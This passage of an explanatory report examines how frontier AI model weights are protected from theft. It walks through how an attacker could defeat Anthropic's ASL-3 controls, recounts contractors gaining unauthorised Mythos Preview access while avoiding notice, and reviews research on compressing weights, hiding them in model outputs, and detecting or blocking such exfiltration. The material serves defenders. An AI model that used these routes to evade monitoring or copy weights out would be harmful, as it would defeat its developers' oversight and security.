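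A more capable attacker would steal a session token, a piece of data that a browser keeps after sign-in so that the user does not have to sign in again for every request. Someone who copies the token can often act as the employee without the password or the key. The attacker probably has to run something on the employee's laptop to get it, which binary allowlisting makes harder. Device authorisation may not help at this stage, because Anthropic describes it as a limit on which devices can sign in, and the token comes from a sign-in that has already happened.

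Network source rules are designed to stop an attacker from using a stolen credential on an outside machine, even if the attacker has got round the sign-in checks. The token is valid, but the system rejects the request because it comes from outside the approved networks.

Someone might, however, forget to apply the rule to one storage system. Tokens for privileged cloud accounts expire within an hour, and one stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average. An attacker copying ten megabytes per second could take 18 gigabytes in that time, less than 2 per cent of a one-terabyte checkpoint. To copy the rest, the attacker would need a steady supply of new tokens, and each theft would give the monitoring system another chance to detect the attack.

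A determined attacker would therefore take control of the employee's own laptop instead of using an outside machine. The attacker's requests then come from an approved device on an approved network, and the employee supplies the hardware key when required. The attacker still has to get past binary allowlisting, but might do so by exploiting a flaw in an approved program.

Two-person approval now becomes the most important barrier. It works well if the employee has no access to the weights and a colleague examines the request carefully rather than approving it out of habit. It may not apply at all if the employee already has permanent access. After that, the attacker has to cross the barriers between networks, find somewhere to put the weights and move several terabytes slowly enough to avoid an alarm.

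| What the attacker controls | Controls that offer little further protection | Main controls still in the way |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's password, used from an outside machine | None | Hardware keys, device authorisation, network source rules |
| A copied session token, used from an outside machine | Hardware keys, possibly device authorisation | Network source rules, hourly re-authentication |
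| The employee's approved laptop | All five sign-in, device and source controls | Two-person approval, segmentation, storage restrictions, bandwidth limits, monitoring |
| An administrator account for sign-ins and cloud policies | Potentially also two-person approval, segmentation and storage restrictions | Bandwidth limits and monitoring, if other people administer them |

Hardware keys, device authorisation, hourly re-authentication and network source rules all assume that the employee controls their own computer. They therefore provide very little protection against an attacker who has taken control of the laptop, although they provide several layers against one who has only a password.

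Administrator accounts may be another shared weakness. If the same person can register hardware keys, enrol devices and appoint approvers, an attacker who takes over that person's account can defeat three controls at once. Someone who can edit the cloud policies might be able to remove both the storage restrictions and the network source rules. Anthropic has not published how it divides these powers, so outsiders cannot tell how many independent layers the ten controls provide.

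### Whom the standard is meant to stop

Anthropic aims to protect ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, and against what it calls unsophisticated insiders. The ASL-3 standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with a new chain of attacks or by compromising an employee. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days.

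The standard also excludes sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes any engineer who works on those systems but not skilled hackers elsewhere in the company who lack this access.

Two-person approval most directly restrains the employees who can request temporary access to weights, and those employees are outside the scope of the standard. The control still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim that its programme as a whole would stop them.

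The exclusion also weakens the protection against outsiders. The standard covers criminal groups, but a group that takes over the laptop of an engineer with permanent access can do much of what that engineer can. A developer that wants to stop criminals therefore has to limit what even its trusted employees can do.

In April, Anthropic added the caveat that it occasionally gave Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access, which increased the risk of exposing sensitive data, although the model had no permission to manage access controls. The ten controls are mainly designed around people, their devices and their sessions, so hardware keys and hourly sign-ins make less sense for an AI agent that runs overnight on a company server.

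*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons why protecting model weights will become harder. Anthropic is adding computers from several providers whose security varies in quality. AI models are improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can adapt. And as Anthropic makes its models harder to misuse or copy through the API, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

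### The dispute over whether Anthropic met its standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the company activated ASL-3 that month. The revision narrowed the company's commitment under the ASL-3 standard, which no longer covered employees with access to systems that process weights.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the company still fell short of the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic relies on other companies' data centres and lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services among the ways customers reach Opus 4.6. The standard is supposed to protect against corporate espionage, which the post says has to include espionage by the cloud companies themselves, because they control the machines and may be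 competitors. Anthropic replied that it applies its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments too and had made no exceptions for them.

The post identifies a possible route for theft but does not claim that anyone has used it. Its argument is strongest on physical access, since none of the ten published controls would obviously stop a data-centre technician from tampering with a machine while it runs a model. It is unclear whether the standard covers such a technician. A technician who steals weights for an employer is a corporate spy, whom the standard covers, but also has access to a system that processes weights, and would fall outside the standard if its exclusion for people with such access extends to a supplier's staff. Anthropic's reply does not resolve this. Even if the company applies the same controls everywhere, it may be unable to stop a data centre's owner from stealing weights.

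Earlier versions of the policy combined general goals with lists of required controls. Anthropic found the lists too rigid and dropped them in version 3, though it kept the ASL levels. Its security staff now have more room to replace an outdated measure with a better one. But outsiders have fewer specific requirements to check, so critics have to argue about whether weights are "highly protected" instead of whether a particular control exists.

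In February, the company redacted part of its description of two-person approval, and by August it had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing the exact weaknesses would help attackers, but a control with an undisclosed exception may be much weaker than its one-sentence description suggests.

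Independent reviewers could examine the unredacted version. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which are general standards for security and AI management. Meeting them would help show that a company follows its procedures, but they do not test whether a criminal group could steal a frontier model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers external review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can demand such a review. The Trust had not done so by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

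### The hardening that began in April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. When necessary, this took priority over other work, including research. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company was adding new infrastructure quickly, and staff were using so many autonomous AI agents that the existing methods of controlling and monitoring access no longer suited the company.

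Several of the changes address weaknesses shown in the walk-through above. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, so an attacker who takes over a random laptop is less likely to reach the weights without asking anyone for approval. Removing automated accounts may help just as much as removing people's, because a program cannot touch a hardware key and often relies on a stored secret that an intruder can copy.

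Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This is stricter than a bandwidth limit, which slows a thief down but lets some data through. To send data out, an intruder now has to find a destination the company has allowed or change the rules. The change suggests that at least some clusters still allowed outgoing connections by default two months after the company listed egress limits first among its notable controls.

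Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder on one machine cannot simply pretend to be a trusted program on another. Anthropic also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments where it runs workloads, and expanded monitoring of individual machines so staff can see unexpected behaviour as it happens.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers stopped training models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

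The scale of the effort shows that Anthropic took the problem seriously, but it is hard to judge how much safer the weights became because the company does not say how many accounts lost access, how many exceptions to the outbound block remain, or what the exit criteria were. It admits that the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. A misconfigured outside environment later allowed Claude models to reach real computer systems in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

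### The API key that reached Mythos Preview

The month the hardening began, an outsider told Anthropic about a problem at its data-labelling vendors, whose contractors write and rate answers used to train models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic confirmed the tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work.

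The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected customers. The model ran there without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that the contractors had not broken into its core networks or obtained weights or customer data.

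Anthropic took 90 minutes to respond once it learned of the problem, but Mythos Preview had already been accessible for more than 12 days. The company heard about the misuse from an outsider, and without that tip the misuse might have continued.

The incident did not test most of the ten controls. An API key lets its holder query a model while the weights remain on the company's servers. The contractors also used the vendor's environment, not the public API. Similar rules could still have helped. A key that worked only from approved addresses and for the assigned models would have been much less useful, and one that expired every hour would have forced the contractors to exploit the flaw repeatedly.

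Anthropic had also overlooked a larger problem on its human feedback platforms, where, from May 2025 until April 2026, about 50,000 people used its models without the biological filters. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so one mistake disabled both a preventive and a detective control. A later review of the stored conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company acknowledged that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

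These platforms also gave attackers an easier way in than Anthropic's own offices. Vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted the workers, and the company admitted that before April an attacker could probably have been hired by a vendor. An attacker who wanted to use a restricted model, but did not need its weights, could have avoided Anthropic's own recruitment checks.

In April, Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* described a similar case, in which a small group gained access with the help of a worker who opened the model to colleagues. The group guessed the model's online location from the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models. It knew these formats from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. The group reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic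 would not notice. If so, monitoring for dangerous requests would not have detected it.

It is unclear whether this was the same incident. Both accounts involve contractors and unauthorised access to Mythos in April, but one describes a key obtained through a software flaw and the other a guessed address. A security professional told Fortune (2026) that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. He was guessing what a stronger attacker could do, and offered no evidence that China had gained access.

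### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI described similar controls in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). More than one person must approve access to storage that holds sensitive weights. The storage connects to OpenAI's research systems through private links, which reduces its exposure to the internet. The research environment can send data only to approved destinations, a form of default blocking that OpenAI announced about two years before Anthropic's hardening. However, the description covers the research environment, and a thief could also look for copies of the weights on the machines that serve customers.

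OpenAI's security requirements also depend on what a model can do. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" capability level in its safety framework. It strengthened the controls for internal work on the model and paused any work that did not meet them, Reuters reported. This resembles Anthropic's decision in April to put security ahead of research, but OpenAI applied its requirements to work on one model, whereas Anthropic changed systems across the company. A rule for one model is quicker to introduce, but it may leave weaknesses in shared systems, such as the administrator accounts that manage everyone's access.

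Google DeepMind gives less detail about individual controls and more about the level of protection it thinks a model should have. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale to recommend protection at about SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it.

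These targets are easier than Anthropic's ASL-3 to compare with other companies' targets, because RAND describes the attackers and security measures for each level. They are recommendations for the whole industry, so they commit Google DeepMind to less than they may seem to. The framework argues that one developer's security does much less good if others with equally capable models do not match it, because a thief can steal from the least protected company.

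## Experiments on copying weights out and noticing it

Model weights are much larger than most things a spy would want to steal. Copying out the weights of a leading model can take days if the developer limits outgoing traffic the way Anthropic does, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Researchers have tested ways for a thief to shorten this time and for a developer to lengthen it.

### How long the copying takes

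The calculation is simple:

time to copy = size ÷ (compression factor × permitted rate)

In an example with invented numbers, a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they fill 2 terabytes. A thief who can send out 10 megabits per second needs about 18.5 days to copy them. If the developer has a 5 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, the chance of noticing before the copy is complete is 1 − 0.95^18.5, or about 61 per cent.

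A thief who first compresses the weights sixteenfold needs only about 28 hours, and the chance of being noticed falls to about 6 per cent:

| Illustrative case | Time to copy | Chance that the developer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size weights, 10 Mbit/s, 5% a day | 18.5 days | 61% |
| Compressed sixteenfold | 28 hours | 6% |
| Compressed sixteenfold, daily chance of noticing raised to 20% | 28 hours | 23% |
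| Compressed sixteenfold, limit lowered to 1 Mbit/s | 11.6 days | 45% |

To get back to 61 per cent through better monitoring alone, the developer would have to raise the daily chance of noticing from 5 to about 56 per cent. Lowering the limit to about 0.6 megabits per second would have the same effect and is probably easier on a system that has little reason to send data out.

The calculation optimistically assumes that each day gives the developer a new chance to notice the theft. If nobody monitors the route the thief has chosen, staff are no more likely to notice the theft on the tenth day than on the first. A slower theft may also be harder to detect. The extra days help most when staff use them to look in new places.

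### How far a thief can compress a model

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to work at full speed. A thief can accept a file that is useless at first and repair it later on other computers. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far the weights can be compressed under this looser requirement.

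Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups, finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook, and replaces each group with the number of the most similar codebook entry. It repeats the process on the remaining errors one to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and trains the model further to recover what it lost.

The researchers tried this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The reductions below are relative to weights stored at 16 bits each.

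| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction | MMLU score before | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8× | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14× | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28× | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5× | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7× | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11× | 70.5 | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. At that size, the small model lost only 1.6 points on the exam but became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the exam score alone understates the damage.

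The larger model lost far more, probably in part because the researchers repaired it with 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text instead of a billion. A well-funded thief could afford much more repair than either model received. To check that the repair did not simply teach the models from scratch, the researchers gave the same training to models with random weights, which still scored close to chance.

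The abstract also mentions compression of up to 100 times, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers compressed Llama-3-70B to about 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction, and found that the rebuilt weights were numerically close to the originals. They did not test whether the rebuilt model could still answer questions.

Compression also helps a thief less if the developer has already compressed the model, and companies commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of full size. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model is about 144 gigabytes whatever its original format. That is about a fourteenth of the size of the 16-bit version but more than a quarter of the size of a 4-bit one. Developers should therefore base their limits on the size of the smallest useful copy of a model rather than the size of the stored file.

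### Three defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights themselves to make theft harder or easier to trace.

The first makes the weights harder to compress. The researchers gave a small model extra training that penalised similarities between the rows of its weight tables, because compression exploits such similarities. After this training, the model was only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. In the example above, that would add less than three hours to a 28-hour theft.

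The second, proposed by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, is to keep changing the weights during a theft. A developer can rotate certain weight tables in a language model in a way that changes the numbers but not the model's answers. If the developer does this every few minutes, the pieces a thief copies at different times should not fit together.

The researchers found that the rotations cancel out when the thief multiplies the right pairs of tables together, and that standard algebra can then put the pieces into a common form. They recovered a working layer with few resources by inserting it into a smaller model, but relearning a whole model at once was much harder. Their attack shows that a developer should not rely on rotation alone, although they did not use it to rebuild an entire stolen model.

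The researchers found the third defence most promising. It hides a watermark in each copy's weights that records when and where the developer deployed it. If the model later turns up elsewhere, the developer can tell which copy leaked and investigate the data centre where it was deployed. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second per layer, and the watermark remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

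That is a mild test, because the researchers' own compression attack retrains a model on at least 50 million tokens and also alters the weights that carry the watermark. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. A developer can also use a watermark to detect a theft only after it has happened, and only if they can examine the stolen copy.

### Hiding weights in a model's answers

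An attacker who controls the machine running a public AI model could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to customers. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data is called steganography. Public AI services send customers large amounts of data every day, so the attacker may not need a suspicious connection to an unknown server to copy the weights out.

Brown and colleagues estimate how fast this could work for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They assume that the attacker controls 200,000 customer accounts, or 0.2 per cent of the service's daily users, and can use a tenth of the data each account receives. With these assumptions, the formula gives very different times depending on what the service produces:

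| What each account receives in a day | Full-size weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

These are rough estimates, and the researchers call 32-fold compression extreme. The type of output matters more than the compression, so the researchers suggest keeping the language model on machines that send out only text, and producing images, speech and video elsewhere. An attacker on the language model's machine would then have to copy the weights out through text, which is the slowest route.

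### Checking answers by recomputing them

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect the hidden data. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get almost the same answer. An attacker who hides data in the answer has to change some of the tokens.

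The service records every prompt, answer and seed, along with the exact model version. A separate verification server then reruns a random sample using a trusted copy of the model, and security staff investigate large differences. The verification server already has the complete answer, so it can check all the tokens in one pass. According to Rinberg and colleagues, hardware typically processes text three to ten times faster this way than when it generates it token by token.

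Even an honest server can give different answers when it runs the same prompt again. Chips add long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on how busy they are, and the resulting rounding differences occasionally change which token the model picks. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 5 per cent of the points in the answers, the model continued in more than one way. With a Llama model on their own machines, this happened at only 0.2 per cent of points.

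The verification server therefore estimates whether rounding differences could plausibly have produced each token. An attacker can hide one bit by choosing between two acceptable tokens, but can't hide anything where only one is acceptable without risking detection. Adding up the bits available at each position gives an upper limit on the hidden data, whatever encoding the attacker uses.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker avoiding detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity to carry data. This limit slows the theft at least 200-fold, so copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

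Compression would save the thief some of that time. In the earlier example, it cut the theft from 18.5 days to 28 hours. With a 200-fold slowdown, sending the compressed weights through verified answers would take about 230 days. By then, the developer might have replaced the model with a better one.

The paper gives two false-alarm rates, less than 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. Because the test judges individual tokens, an honest 500-token answer would contain about five falsely flagged tokens at 1 per cent, while only about one such answer in 20 would contain any at 0.01 per cent. At either rate, staff would have to look for patterns across many answers instead of treating each flag as a theft. The researchers leave open how best to do this, since an attacker might spread the data over many users or concentrate it on one machine.

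Checking a random sample of messages is enough to catch a careless attacker. If 1 per cent of messages carry hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in two-kilobyte messages sends about 500 million messages, so even the larger sample is only about 0.0025 per cent of a day's traffic.

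The scheme also requires that the attacker cannot alter the logs, predict which messages the developer will check, choose the random seeds or send data through another channel, such as the timing of answers. The verification server must remain secure too. If one administrator account controls both the service and the verification server, an attacker who steals it can defeat the scheme.

Rinberg and colleagues expect the overhead to be small but do not give a total. The developer has to spend computing time on verification, keep complete logs, and maintain a second system that exactly reproduces how the first one chooses tokens. The verification server would also have to account for speculative decoding, which many services use to speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the text.

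The verification server also holds another copy of the weights, but it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so the developer can restrict its outgoing traffic much more tightly than a public service's. If the service holds back answers until they pass, verification can block a leak as well as reveal it, but the answers are somewhat delayed.

### Keeping weights secret while a chip uses them

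Limits and verification are both designed for cases where an intruder can read the weights. Encryption protects the weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them at that stage by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware that even the computer's administrator should not be able to look inside.

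The developer first needs to know that the remote machine really has this protection. It finds out through attestation, which typically works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and certifies it.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
3. The developer's key server sends the machine a fresh random number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old reply.
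4. The hardware signs a report containing the hash and the random number.
5. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the key for the weights in a form that only the protected environment can open.

Attestation confirms which software is running, but not whether it has flaws. An attacker who finds a bug in an approved program may still be able to extract the weights from a machine that passes every check. An attacker who extracted the chip's signing key could also forge a report for an unprotected machine and receive the key to the weights.

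For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements and placed confidential computing fourth in importance. OpenAI is working on confidential computing systems with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. But Gekker and colleagues point out that the industry has no common standard for attestation across different makers' chips. Also, most current work covers running models rather than training them, although training systems hold equally sensitive checkpoints and methods.

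Isolation makes detection harder, because tools that cannot inspect the protected environment may miss an attack there. Responders may also struggle to investigate without opening the environment and exposing what it protects. A developer therefore has to decide in advance what the environment will log and who may read the logs.

### Physical attacks and CloakLM

In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain that Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts data on its way between the main processor and the AI chip, but leaves the weights readable in the AI chip's own memory. The chip blocks unauthorised programs from reading that memory, but someone who attaches equipment directly to the hardware might still be able to read it.

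Researchers have published attacks that copy models out of systems without confidential computing. Hermes rebuilt a model from recorded traffic between a computer and its AI chip. TunnelS copied the chip's memory while the model kept running, using altered driver software on a machine that was not running the model. Encrypting the connection should defeat the Hermes attack, but many services do not use confidential computing. Jain and colleagues cite delays of roughly 10 to 20 per cent as one reason. A single unprotected machine in a large cluster also breaks the protection.

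CloakLM is software for making stolen memory harder to interpret. Ordinary software loads a model's layers in order and stores them in long continuous blocks, which helps an attacker work out where each part belongs. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in two-megabyte pieces. It also fills the connection to the AI chip with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over it.

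The researchers copied memory using the TunnelS method and tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model produced a known correct answer. They rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in that time when it was used. In a software simulation of the Hermes attack, shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of a small stolen image classifier from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two answers.

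CloakLM caused no measurable delay in answering requests. The extra traffic added 9 seconds to the loading time of a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds to that of a model with 30 billion. It also slowed copying, so that 48 gigabytes of memory took more than eight minutes to copy instead of 45 seconds. Eight minutes is still very short, so the protection depends mainly on the shuffling. Limits on the developer's internet traffic would not help against a thief who can carry a drive out of the building.

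Scattering the weights does not encrypt them. Each two-megabyte piece still contains about a million readable 16-bit weights, and a cleverer attacker might match pieces by their statistical patterns instead of trying every order. The rotation defence that Brown and colleagues defeated had a similar weakness, because it rearranged the weights without removing the information needed to restore them.

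Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder, and they assume that the attacker has not compromised the computer running the model. An intruder who controls that computer can look up where each piece is, so CloakLM is of little use in the scenario that Rinberg and colleagues consider, where the attacker has that control.

### A dedicated device for the weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a more radical proposal, the secure weight module. This would be a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and performs all the calculations that use them. Other machines could send it a prompt and receive an answer, but it would have no command for reading out the weights.

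The device would have no operating system or general-purpose software, so attackers would have far fewer places to look for bugs. Its simplicity might also allow engineers to prove mathematically that certain leaks are impossible, which is impractical for an ordinary AI chip and all the software around it. The experts ranked the module eighth in importance.

The sealed device's answers could still reveal something about the weights. Designers would have to limit what they reveal, perhaps by returning only the most likely tokens, adding measured noise or watching for suspicious series of questions. Banks and other organisations already keep encryption keys in similar devices, but cryptographers spent decades working out which operations such a device can safely offer. No comparable research exists for AI models. A device with fixed functions may also become obsolete when researchers change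 how models work, so designers may have to develop the hardware and the model together.

### What the NSA's warning means for encryption

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies pose a threat to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. At the time, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI were urging immediate adoption of advanced encryption. Daily Sabah links their call to concern about how well AI models can solve complex mathematical problems.

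The agency did not specify the discoveries, so the warning is hard to act on. A mathematical advance against one kind of encryption may not weaken another, and developers use different kinds for different purposes. They usually encrypt stored weights with a symmetric method, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. They use public-key methods, which rely on a pair of related keys, to establish shared secrets between machines over a network and to produce digital signatures.

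A break in public-key cryptography would be especially serious because hardware sign-in keys, signed software, secure network connections and attestation all rely on public-key signatures or key exchange. A flaw in a common algorithm could weaken all of these layers at once, much as a stolen administrator account can.

A thief could copy an encrypted checkpoint today and keep it in the hope of decrypting it later. The danger depends partly on how long the contents stay valuable. An old model may be worth little in five years, but private training data or customers' conversations could still cause harm if exposed. The warning is not a reason to stop encrypting weights, because an attacker without the key still has to find another way to read them.

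Some layers, such as a hardware cap on outgoing data or a guarded room, do not depend on encryption and would keep working if an important algorithm failed. For the rest, developers need to know where they use each algorithm and be able to replace it quickly. That is usually possible in software, but the signing method built into a chip for attestation may be impossible to change without replacing the chip.

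## Insiders: the theft at Google and the sabotage at ByteDance

Hardware keys, encryption and isolated networks mainly keep out people who should have no access. Insiders already have some access because their work requires it. At Google, an engineer used his access to copy confidential designs for AI supercomputers. At ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, an intern allegedly altered code to disrupt a research project.

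### How the files left Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run efficiently in the company's supercomputing data centres, and he had permission to read confidential documents about those centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded such documents to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

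The files Ding took covered GPU software, the design of Google's own AI chips, its custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. The trade secrets in the charges are designs and specifications rather than model weights.

The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500 files, and a year later prosecutors counted more than 1,000. At trial, according to Courthouse News, they put the total at 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, and the case focused on 105 that they said contained trade secrets. At 100 kilobytes a page, the whole collection would be 1.4 gigabytes. An egress limit of ten megabytes per second would hold up a large checkpoint for a day but let these documents through in under two and a half minutes.

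Google guarded its buildings and controlled entry with badges. It authenticated every device on its network, required two-factor sign-in, and logged transfers to services such as Google Drive. It also ran data-loss prevention software, which watches for confidential material leaving the network.

Ding got past that system by copying text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading the PDFs. A Google security manager testified that the copying and pasting removed information identifying Google as the author (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). This suggests that the system relied at least partly on information attached to a file and less on the text inside it.

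Prosecutors and Ding's lawyers disagreed about how well Google had restricted the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Prosecutors said that only employees whose duties related to the trade secrets could open them. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. Both claims could be true, since the 105 disputed documents were a small part of what he took. The law requires only "reasonable measures" to protect a trade secret, so the guilty verdict does not mean that Google's controls were strong.

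### How Google found out

Within a month of Ding's first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, wrote to him about a job as its chief technology officer. Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing AI supercomputers, and he did not tell Google about either company.

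Google first noticed Ding's activity on or shortly after 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. An investigator questioned him by 8 December. Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the non-public Google information he held, and did not mention the documents he had uploaded in the previous year.

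Google apparently believed him. According to the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement. A search of the transfer logs on 8 December would probably have revealed the earlier uploads, and Google could have tried to secure the account before he made another copy.

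On the day Ding gave these assurances, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States, as the colleague had on 4 and 6 December. Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work. Google had an alarm that compared where employees signed in to its network with where their badges were scanned. The alarm should have gone off if Ding signed in from China on those days, but the indictment describes it only in general terms. Investigators later discovered from camera footage that the colleague had scanned the badge.

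Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity, and only then found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, which had begun some 19 months earlier. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

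Google had therefore logged the theft, and the logs were good enough to reconstruct what Ding had done. But nobody looked at them until long afterward, when news of a public event in another country prompted a search.

### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stand. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

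Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison, while the defence asked for home confinement, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google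 AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, although prosecutors say an affiliated company received a seven per cent stake in return for capital.

The acquittal matters for defenders because it changes the likely motive. In June, Chhabria wrote that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). A developer that screens its staff only for ties to foreign governments could miss someone like him. It would do better to also ask about outside jobs and companies, and occasionally check the answers.

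### The accusations at ByteDance

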